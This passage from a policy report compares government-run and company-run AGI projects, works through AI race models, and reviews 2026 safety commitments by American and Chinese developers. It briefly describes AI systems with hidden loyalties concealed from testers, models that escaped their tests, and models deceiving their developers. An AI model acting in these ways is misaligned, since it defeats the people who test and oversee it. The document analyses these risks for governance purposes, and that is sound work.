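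The fullest argument for a government project came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected one by 2027 or 2028. The case needs four premises:

1. AGI would bring a large military advantage, so foreign intelligence services will try hard to steal it.
2. A state can protect a model from those services and a company can't.
3. Companies in competition can't afford to slow down when a model looks dangerous, but a single project could.
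4. Decisions about something so powerful belong with people whom voters can remove.

The premise about theft is plausible even if the first country to AGI would not win everything, because a model that could find unknown flaws in an enemy's networks would be worth stealing long before it met any definition of AGI.

The evidence on whether state ownership would protect AI models better is mixed. According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), developers could not at the time reach the highest of five security levels, which would withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Companies need help from governments, but governments can give it without owning the companies. Governments also lose secrets, as when the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Moscow while working on the Manhattan Project. In 2017, criminals and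 foreign agents used hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and one attack disrupted British hospitals.

A single American project would end the competition among American companies, and in formal models of such races, fewer competitors often mean less danger. The project could also combine the companies' chips and use the longer lead to test its models. But it would still have a Chinese rival, and its leaders might not want to stop. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, which removed the original reason for building one. The Manhattan Project continued, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left on moral grounds because of the finding.

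The premise about voters is strong in principle, but the Manhattan Project offers little support for it. The project spent about $2 billion in the 1940s, and most members of Congress who voted for the money had no idea what it was for. Even Harry Truman, the vice-president, learned the details only after he became president. A modern project could have better oversight, but its supporters would have to design it in advance and accept less secrecy.

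### The case against it

Opponents also start from the premise that AGI would be extremely powerful, and then add three others:

1. AGI could replace the soldiers, officials and analysts whose cooperation every leader now needs.
2. A single project would put this power in few hands, and secrecy would hide how they used it.
3. Rival governments would see the project as a threat and act before it succeeded.

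Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders who want to seize power illegally need many people to cooperate. Some of those people refuse, but AI systems might not. A head of state or of a company could build systems loyal to one person instead of to an institution, or hide such a loyalty from testers. A small group could also keep the strongest systems to itself and use them to plan and carry out a coup.

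This danger exists in private companies too, so it isn't an argument for leaving everything to them. Forethought proposes remedies that would help in either case. Developers would train models to refuse to help with a coup, outsiders would check the models for hidden loyalties, and several institutions would have access to the best systems. A single secret project makes the last two harder. With several developers, a government can also use one company's model to check another's.

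Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) argues that the beliefs that make a race attractive also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would let one country dominate all others, China would have a strong reason to sabotage an American project, or even attack it, before it succeeded. Hurrying to finish first would also leave less time to learn how to control the system. And if the United States won, the people in charge of the system would have enough power to threaten American democracy.

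Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma. Each country would prefer that neither raced, but will race if it expects the other to. Reliable information about the rival could therefore be enough to stop a race, which would not be true if each country gained by racing whatever the other did. The argument is convincing against a public, all-out race for a decisive advantage, but weaker against a modest project, which a rival might not fear enough to attack. It also gives little guidance to a government with good evidence that its rival is already racing and won't stop.

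Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) found that merging the Western projects would have an uncertain effect on racing, because it would end competition among Western companies but could provoke China to go faster. The effect on security was also uncertain, because a single project is easier to guard but more attractive to steal from. Forethought was most confident that a merger would concentrate power, and tentatively opposed one for that reason. The balance would change if the companies could not stop foreign spies from taking their best models, because a rival could then get the benefits of the race without winning it.

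### European and international projects

Europe has no group of leading companies to take over, so a public laboratory there would have a different purpose. In *Building CERN for AI* (2025), the Centre for Future Generations proposed one that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI and give Europe an alternative to foreign models. The name refers to the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together. The Centre estimated that the AI laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, about the price of the EU's seven planned AI gigafactories.

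CERN is a good precedent for states that want to share an expensive machine, but its rules are poorly suited to dangerous knowledge. Its founding convention keeps it out of military work and requires it to publish its results. A laboratory that built a model like Heron couldn't safely publish the weights. It would need guards, security clearances and rules about which governments could use the model, and it would resemble CERN less as its models gained new abilities.

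Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis went further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). They proposed banning the development of advanced AI everywhere except at a single international institution. This would remove the foreign rival that a national project leaves in place. But every government would have to trust the institution and know that nobody was breaking the ban. Governments able to arrange that would have less need for a joint laboratory.

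Forethought has suggested Intelsat as a more limited model. Western countries founded the organisation in 1964 to run communication satellites. Members held shares in proportion to their investment, and the American member began with 61 per cent. A similar AGI project could start with a few allies and admit others later. Keeping most of the control might persuade the United States to join, but it might also make its allies hesitate.

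### State-owned and company-owned developers compared

No government has yet owned a frontier AI developer. State-backed laboratories exist, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Abu Dhabi institute that built the Falcon models, but none has had to decide what to do with the world's most capable model. Any comparison of state and private ownership is therefore based on better evidence about companies than about states.

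| | Company-owned developer | State-owned developer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release? | Managers, directors and the government | The government that wants the system | Recent cases for companies, analogy for states |
| Who can inspect it? | Regulators and outside testers, where law or the company lets them in | Officials and legislators with security clearance | Existing law |
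| What can secrecy hide? | Accidents, methods and the terms of investment | All of these, and possibly the project itself | Recent cases for companies, history for states |
| Who is liable? | The company | The state, within limits it sets for itself | Existing law and past court cases |
| Who gains from haste? | Investors, managers and staff with shares | Officials who fear a rival or want the credit | Evidence about incentives, little about their effect on safety |

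Outsiders have already stopped company releases, as the American government did with Mythos. A government that owned the developer would have more power to stop a release but might be less willing to use it. An outside government loses little when a release is delayed, whereas an owner would have paid for the model, would probably want to use it, and would have to admit its own mistake to stop it. The history of the atomic bomb supports this worry, but it is one wartime example, and governments have cancelled many expensive weapons programmes in peacetime.

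The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a military project could avoid the checks that a company faces. A civilian public laboratory need not be secretive. Abu Dhabi's institute published the weights of its Falcon models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their best models. Private companies can also be opaque about their funding. DeepSeek's investors have put in more than 150 billion yuan, and the public has had to piece together the terms from registry entries and press reports. If DeepSeek goes ahead with its reported plan to list in Shanghai, it will have to publish much more about its finances, though not necessarily about its safety tests.

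The difference is clearest in liability. People harmed by a company can sue it in an ordinary court, but they can sue the US federal government only where Congress has allowed it, and Congress has kept immunity for policy decisions left to officials' discretion. In 1984 a judge held the government responsible for some of the cancers among people who had lived downwind of the nuclear tests in Nevada, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 1987 because that immunity covered the conduct of the tests. Congress created a compensation scheme in 1990, almost four decades after the tests began. People harmed by a state-run model might face the same obstacle, and the government could also withhold classified evidence about what the model had done.

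Both private and state ownership can give people reasons to rush. Commercial investors in DeepSeek's first round agreed to keep their shares for five years unless the company listed earlier, according to 凤凰网, so an early listing would let them take their profits sooner. Graylin and colleagues report that the party assesses Chinese regional leaders on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability, and a fast launch helps them on three of the four. Public ownership would remove the investors' motive but not the officials'. In 1986 NASA, which had no shareholders, launched the space shuttle *Challenger* on a freezing morning after engineers at a contractor had warned against it, and all seven people on board died.

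## Does rivalry lower safety standards?

State and private owners can both have reasons to hurry, so ownership alone can't explain why a developer lowers its safety standards. Competition may explain more. Suppose careful testing would delay Heron, the imaginary hacking model, by two months, and a rival is only one month behind. Heron's developer may shorten the tests to stay ahead, and the rival may then shorten its own. In this race to the bottom, each company has about the same chance of winning as before, but whichever model arrives first is more dangerous. Formal models predict when this should happen, but events since 2024 only partly fit those predictions.

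### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much later work starts from. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

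A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's success. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

By giving up a little safety, a team improves its chance of winning but makes its own victory more dangerous. It keeps cutting until the gain and the risk balance. Once no team can do better by changing its safety level alone, the race has reached a Nash equilibrium. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, all n teams settle on the same level:

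safety = μ ÷ (e × n)

Teams choose total safety if the formula gives more than 1. More enmity and more teams both reduce safety. With more teams, each expects to win less often, so it gives less weight to the danger of winning with a careless design. A higher μ increases safety, because skill then decides the race and teams gain little by skimping on precautions.

The effect of information is more surprising. With μ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

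| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The risk of disaster is always lowest when no team knows any of the capabilities. When every team knows all of them, the leader reduces its safety to the size of its lead divided by e, which is just low enough that overtaking isn't worth the risk for the second team. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent.

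More teams usually mean more danger, but not when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody can measure μ or e for real developers. The result on information also depends on the design of the model. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that public information is usually safer than private. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. The second effect outweighs the first only when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. Published measurements of the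 gap between American and Chinese models are therefore most dangerous if both governments believe that a lead of a few months decides who wins.

### Two teams, worked through

A simpler version, in which two teams each choose between careful and hasty work, shows why trust matters. Careful work is safe with probability 0.9 and hasty work with probability 0.6. A hasty team always beats a careful one, and if both make the same choice, each is equally likely to win. The table shows how much each combination of choices is worth to one team.

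| This team | Its rival | Value | If e = 0.4 | If e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.9 × (1 − e/2) | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Hasty | Careful | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Careful | Hasty | 0.6 × (1 − e) | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Hasty | Hasty | 0.6 × (1 − e/2) | 0.48 | 0.36 |

A team does better by hurrying against a hasty rival if enmity (e) is above 0, and against a careful rival if e is above 2/3, since 0.6 then exceeds 0.9 × (1 − e/2). So if e is 0.8, both teams hurry whatever they expect of each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each ends up with 0.36 when it would have had 0.54 if both had been careful.

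When enmity (e) is below 2/3, a team prefers to be careful if its rival is careful too, so its choice depends on how far it trusts the rival. If it thinks the rival will be careful with probability p, care is the better choice when p is greater than 2e ÷ (2 − e). That threshold is 50 per cent at an enmity of 0.4 and 86 per cent at 0.6, where a modest doubt about the rival is enough to start the race.

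In this example, a disaster is no worse than a rival's victory when enmity is at its maximum. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* In their model, two states can either pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if they race. If losing control would be bad enough, pausing serves each state's own interest. Making disaster worse also favours caution in the two-team example. If a disaster is worth −0.5 instead of 0, the enmity at which a team cuts safety despite having a careful rival rises from 2/3 to 1, the maximum.

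But the severity of a disaster does not affect the choice of a team whose rival is already hasty. A hasty design will win whatever the team does, so the risk of disaster is 40 per cent either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proves a similar result for a more elaborate race, in which rivals always deploy too early. Fear of disaster can therefore keep two rivals careful if both already are, but it may not stop two who are already racing. Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful, partly because a state in their model can pause and still win if its lead is big enough. Two of them work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, though anyone can check the mathematics.

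*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion, that rival states will reduce work on alignment (making AI do what people intend) to the minimum. It assumes that states care only about how capable their own AI is compared with their rival's, and so give no weight to disaster. The prisoner's dilemma follows almost directly from this assumption.

### Laggards and safer technology

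Real races last for years, and the competitors learn as they go. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models two states that can wait to understand a technology better, deploy a safer version, or deploy a more capable and more dangerous one. The state that is behind doesn't gamble if it has little hope of winning, but if it is fairly close and enmity is high, it cuts corners on safety, and the leader may respond by taking more risks too. In that case, the world becomes safer if the laggard catches up.

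By this reasoning, China could be more dangerous if it trails the United States by a few months than if it trails by five years or has caught up. Whether the model applies depends on how much Beijing would mind an American victory, and China's policy so far seems aimed more at competing over the use of AI in the long term than at rushing to build AGI first.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the risk of disaster. In the two-team example, suppose a discovery makes hasty work safe with probability 0.8 instead of 0.6. A team facing a careful rival now does better by hurrying if enmity, e, exceeds 2/9. Two teams with an enmity of 0.4, which had been careful, will both hurry, and the risk of disaster doubles from 10 to 20 per cent. If their enmity had been 0.8, they would have been hurrying already, and the same discovery would have halved the risk from 40 to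 20 per cent. Better safety methods therefore help most where rivals are already reckless. Where rivals are still careful, the methods need to be very good, or come with rules that stop developers from using the safety gain to work faster.

### What people do in an experimental race

All these models assume that the competitors calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. In each round, paired players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback after winning or drawing, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each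 further round.

Neither of the main predictions the researchers registered in advance came true. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90 per cent were no more careful than those who faced 60 per cent, and people's general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 players, and the clearest was imitation. In the fullest analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one.

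The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. Being ahead made players significantly more careful in one version of the full analysis but not in the other. Players also risked only their own winnings, while an AI disaster would hurt people outside the race too, which should make haste more tempting than it was in the experiment. The experiment modestly supports the idea that competitors copy each other's recklessness, and it suggests that they may also copy each other's caution.

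### When caution pays

All the race models assume that safety work slows developers down, but it may also attract customers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, describes the usual incentives for companies to make safe products: buyers pay less for dangerous ones, accidents damage a company's reputation, and victims sue. Being first is also worth less than people often think, because later companies can learn from the leader's mistakes.

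Drug companies gain a great deal from being first, yet they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make companies pay for much of the harm they cause. The EU's code of practice does something similar by suggesting 20 business days for most evaluations of the riskiest models. A company can't get ahead of its rivals with a shorter evaluation if officials expect all of them to take the same time.

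These incentives are weaker for frontier AI. A bank can find out whether a model makes mistakes with its accounts, but it can't easily find out whether the model would help a terrorist or escape its developer's control. Many victims of a disaster would never have been customers, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay. Companies therefore gain much more from making models reliable than from preventing catastrophes.

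Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks companies can strengthen these rewards by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies that lost out. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become more interested in the practice after a few people tell them this. He still calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

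In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic encourages rivals to race for capability as well as for safety. Amodei concedes that leading accelerates the field and that a company in second place can still set an example, though a weaker one. The concession weakens his case, because Anthropic also gains commercially from being first.

OpenAI's Sam Altman made a related argument in September 2026, saying that moving effort to safety would have a downside but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Investors don't seem to punish caution automatically. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early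 trading when the company announced a delay in training on 30 November. However, one morning's trading is weak evidence, and the shares had fallen below their launch price the week before.

### The order that the White House shelved

The clearest recent case of competition weakening an American safety measure is the executive order that Trump postponed in May 2026. The White House had planned a signing for 21 May and invited the heads of AI companies to the Oval Office. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the signing after an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said publicly that he didn't want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China.

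The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June cut the government's early access to the most capable hacking models from a maximum of 90 days in the draft to 30. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) links the postponement to the industry's worries about overregulation. Trump gave reporters a vaguer explanation, that he disliked "certain aspects" of the draft (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). Both versions ruled out compulsory licensing, so the shorter review was the main concession.

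Officials had some reason to worry about a 90-day review, because in December the best closed models led the best Chinese open-weight models by about that long. But a review before release doesn't stop a developer from training its next model, and the government can use the model under review. The delay mainly costs the company sales. China's progress was therefore better as a public argument for shortening the review than as a reason to shorten it, and the companies had much more to gain from the change than the country did.

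The order still set aside time for officials to conduct such a review, which no federal arrangement had done before. Competition reduced the new safeguard but did not prevent it.

### Clauses about competitors, and shorter tests

Some developers' safety rules depend partly on what their rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under a similar clause in Anthropic's October 2024 policy, the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

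In terms of the two-team example, such a clause commits a company to being careful for as long as its rivals are. That could build trust if rivals believed it and could see each other's safeguards. But companies can see little of these safeguards before a release, and a developer that wrongly believes a rival has been careless may loosen its own rules, giving the rival a real reason to do the same. Each company in turn can also argue that one more dangerous model adds little risk.

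In February 2026 Anthropic went further and rewrote its policy. Time magazine reported that the company had dropped a promise not to train models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) also attributes the change to competitive pressure. The change came around the time of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but Kaplan's explanation is unusually direct evidence that a company weakened a commitment because of its rivals.

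Evidence on testing time comes mostly from unnamed insiders. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May. The company presented the model the day before Google's annual developer conference. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to assess new models, whereas GPT-4's testers had had six months. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months.

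OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That is plausible for standard questions, which a computer can run and mark overnight, but less convincing for abilities that a skilled person finds only after weeks of trying. The reports show that OpenAI's tests became shorter and that launch dates influenced them, but not how many dangers the company missed as a result.

### Where standards rose

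Rivalry did not simply lower safety standards in 2026. American and Chinese models were closer than ever, yet Washington started to examine new models before release and held some back. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that GPT-5.6 reached the public only on 9 July, after a limited preview that the government had requested. China introduced rules on AI companions and research ethics and drafted export controls on dangerous hacking technology, but officials also pressed organisations to adopt AI agents before standards for them existed.

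Companies slowed down too. According to Voss, OpenAI paused its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in August, after researchers rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking under the company's own framework. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compares that month to a motor race under a caution flag, though the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. In September, Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

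Anthropic then postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow more time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei also promised that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks that even this short wait would limit runaway self-improvement. According to 凤凰网, Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend.

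These events don't refute the race models, which predict that competitors will be less careful than they would be without competition, not that safety must fall every year. AI models became much better at hacking in 2026, and some escaped from their tests, so everyone had more reason for caution. Without rivals, the companies might have waited six months instead of six weeks. But the events count against the most pessimistic race models, in which a company that slows down alone always loses and so never does.

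A more cynical explanation is that the leaders want everyone to slow down for commercial reasons. One hostile comment that 凤凰网 collected from under Amodei's and Altman's posts accused Anthropic of seeking a protected position like a chartered bank's, and OpenAI of begging for a freeze before its money ran out. The suspicion is reasonable when applied to legal limits, which would also bind competitors, but it doesn't explain Anthropic's six-week delay, which gives competitors time to catch up.

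Companies can also continue to race internally while they pause public releases. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that many people who work at Anthropic and OpenAI have stopped believing that the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. If the companies keep such models for their own research, they will appear cautious to customers while using the models to help build more powerful successors. The 14-day wait matters because it limits this internal use, though only briefly.

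### Whose rivalry does the damage?

Most of the evidence for lower safety standards inside companies involves competition between American companies. In May 2024, OpenAI hurried GPT-4o out ahead of Google's conference. Chinese developers were no great threat to OpenAI then, and it would very probably have done the same if China had had no AI industry.

Amodei's figures also suggest that American companies face more pressure from each other than from Chinese developers. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would therefore use up between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China, but nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor.

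Rivalry between states affects safety standards mainly through the rules that all companies face. It gives companies that dislike a rule a patriotic argument against it, as in May 2026. Some of their resistance would exist without rivalry, since even a monopoly would prefer to sell its model without waiting for officials. But their argument is much more persuasive to a president when they can name a foreign competitor.

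Europe has felt the same pressure, although it is not racing to be first. According to the London think tank Chatham House, France and Germany cited competitiveness when they successfully lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for the most general models. Chatham House adds that industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and the wish for growth have since moved the EU from safety towards competitiveness. The Digital Omnibus partly fits that description. It delayed rules for high-risk uses of AI but left the duties for frontier models on schedule.

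Competition between states can also make them stricter about dangers that a rival could exploit. Washington restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models partly because it feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would use them, and the benchmark it created afterwards measures only hacking. A government that fears a rival has good reason to protect model weights and restrict hacking tools. It has less reason to demand months of research into whether a model might deceive its own developer, because that work delays its own side without hindering the rival. State rivalry therefore probably skews safety standards towards dangers a rival could exploit more than it lowers standards overall.

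A national law can end a race to the bottom among one country's companies because it makes all of them wait equally long. If the companies agreed on a delay themselves, they might break competition law. Constantin reports that Amodei has asked for an American antitrust waiver for this reason. Askell and colleagues distinguish such agreements from price-fixing, because competition on price benefits customers, while competition to skip safety tests can hurt customers, the public and the companies themselves. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* warns that competition also helps prevent a concentration of power, so a waiver should cover safety measures and little else.

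A national law leaves foreign rivals free to continue. Amodei responds, and Mowshowitz agrees, that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the United States can protect that lead by limiting China's access to chips.

### Do chip controls reduce safety testing?

Several Chinese developers told Alvin Wang Graylin in Shanghai that American chip limits make AI less safe, because laboratories short of computing power are more likely to cut corners. They said Washington would let China have more computing power if safety were a real American priority (Graylin and colleagues). Engineers also have less time for testing because they spend time adapting models to Chinese chips, which practitioners described as about two generations behind the leading ones.

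The claim that rivalry lowers safety standards is stronger for some kinds of safety work than for others. Testing a model by asking it questions takes little computing power compared with training it, so a company that can train Heron has enough computing power to test it this way. Heron has 400 billion parameters and took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Each token it reads or writes in a test takes about 8 × 10¹¹ operations. A large programme of 100,000 tests, with a million tokens each, would need 8 × 10²² operations, or a third of 1 per cent of the training run.

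A shortage of chips matters more if Heron fails its tests. The developer may have to retrain part of the model and test it again while customers wait for the same chips. Research into new safety methods also needs many experimental training runs. A developer short of resources might be tempted to release Heron with weak safeguards, or to avoid looking for problems it lacks the resources to fix.

Chinese companies do little testing for catastrophic risks, probably less because they lack chips than because their regulators don't require it and the companies mostly treat safety as a matter of following the rules. If they had more chips, they might use them to train bigger models. Washington isn't solely responsible for the shortage, since Beijing has also limited imports of Nvidia's H200.

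Supporters of the controls reply that they give the United States more time. According to Graylin and colleagues, supporters can point to congressional projections that China won't have its own equivalent of the H200 until 2028. Graylin himself thinks the controls do hinder Chinese developers but are becoming less effective overall as those developers adapt. If the controls do lengthen the American lead, American developers could test for longer without falling behind, which is how Amodei reconciles a slower pace at home with strict export controls. But the extra time improves safety only if developers use it for that purpose. Anthropic's six-week delay is one example, but no law requires any American company to use its lead this way.

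The race models support both sides of this dispute. Controls would make it pointless for China to gamble on safety if they put it far behind, but if they leave it only a few months behind, they could keep it where Stafford and colleagues expect the most corner-cutting. Controls may also increase enmity, which never makes the race safer in these models. Chinese contacts told Graylin that their main grievance was now export controls and blacklists rather than tariffs.

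## How developers' safety practices compare across the three systems

Most leading American developers have published rules on when they will hold back a dangerous model. METR proposed such rules in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had adopted them by 2025. Nine are American, and the others are from Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. No Chinese or EU company was on the list, and DeepSeek published its first rules only on 3 December 2026. Published rules are easy to compare, but good rules don't guarantee that a company will keep control of its models.

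### How a safety framework works at OpenAI

A company safety framework lists dangerous abilities, sets thresholds for each, and specifies the safeguards required at each threshold and who decides whether they are good enough. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. A model counts as "High" if it would make an existing route to severe harm easier, and as "Critical" if it would open a new one. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would be Critical for hacking if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

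A model rated High needs safeguards before release, such as refusing dangerous requests and watching for suspicious users. A model rated Critical also needs them during training, because it could do serious harm if someone stole it or it escaped. OpenAI staff send the test results and a description of the safeguards to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation. The company's leaders then decide, and a board committee oversees them.

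This process led to the training pause of August 2026, after researchers rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking. On 18 November OpenAI said publicly that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards, according to 刘晓洁 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. The framework therefore changed what OpenAI did, even though the change set the company back. Its weak point is the final decision, because the leaders who make it are also responsible for revenue and can overrule the advisory group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends removing their power to overrule it.

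### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for stronger safeguards as models gain more dangerous abilities. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped an earlier promise about training and commits the company to outside audits. The Future of Life Institute considers the policy comparatively detailed, but wants numerical thresholds in place of ones that depend on judgement.

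Google DeepMind has extended its Frontier Safety Framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and models that only its own staff use. It remains unclear which body inside the company could stop a launch that the executives wanted.

xAI does use numbers. Under its August 2025 framework, it would release a model only if the model lied in fewer than half of the cases on a particular test of honesty. Outsiders can easily check a threshold like that, but this one is very lenient. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found a more basic problem, that xAI had not specified what it would do if a model crossed a threshold. The 2026 edition repeats the criticism. A threshold with no consequence is only a measurement.

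*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so even the leaders could improve considerably by borrowing from each other.

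Companies can also rewrite these documents whenever they like. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some through clauses about competitors.

### Chinese commitments and DeepSeek's tiers

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by an industry association. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and research frontier risks. The commitments had no thresholds, so it was hard to say what would count as breaking them.

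In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets two thresholds for each risk. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks an intolerable danger. Developers can release a model below the yellow line with routine monitoring. If the model falls between the lines, they need stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and if it crosses the red line, they should suspend development or deployment. Neither organisation can make a company adopt the framework.

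DeepSeek's policy refers to the red lines in the second version of that framework. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares its new model with the best open-weight model and the leading closed ones, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

| Tier | Ability in one risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
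|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Passing the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | The committee's approval, and a written record showing a sufficient margin below the red line |

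DeepSeek approves the release of a model's weights separately from its chatbot and its service for programmers, because downloaded weights do not include guardrails, the filters a company runs on its own servers. Every model whose weights it plans to publish must therefore be tested without guardrails.

The tiers let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone who follows them. Suppose Heron, the imaginary hacking model, scores 74 on a hacking test, the best open model scores 60 and the red line is at 70. Heron is in L2 and fails the red-line analysis. If a careless rival then publishes a model that scores 75, Heron drops to L1, which requires no such analysis. DeepSeek could reply that a model weaker than one already publicly available adds little danger, and the EU's code of practice exempts such models from its security duties for the same reason.

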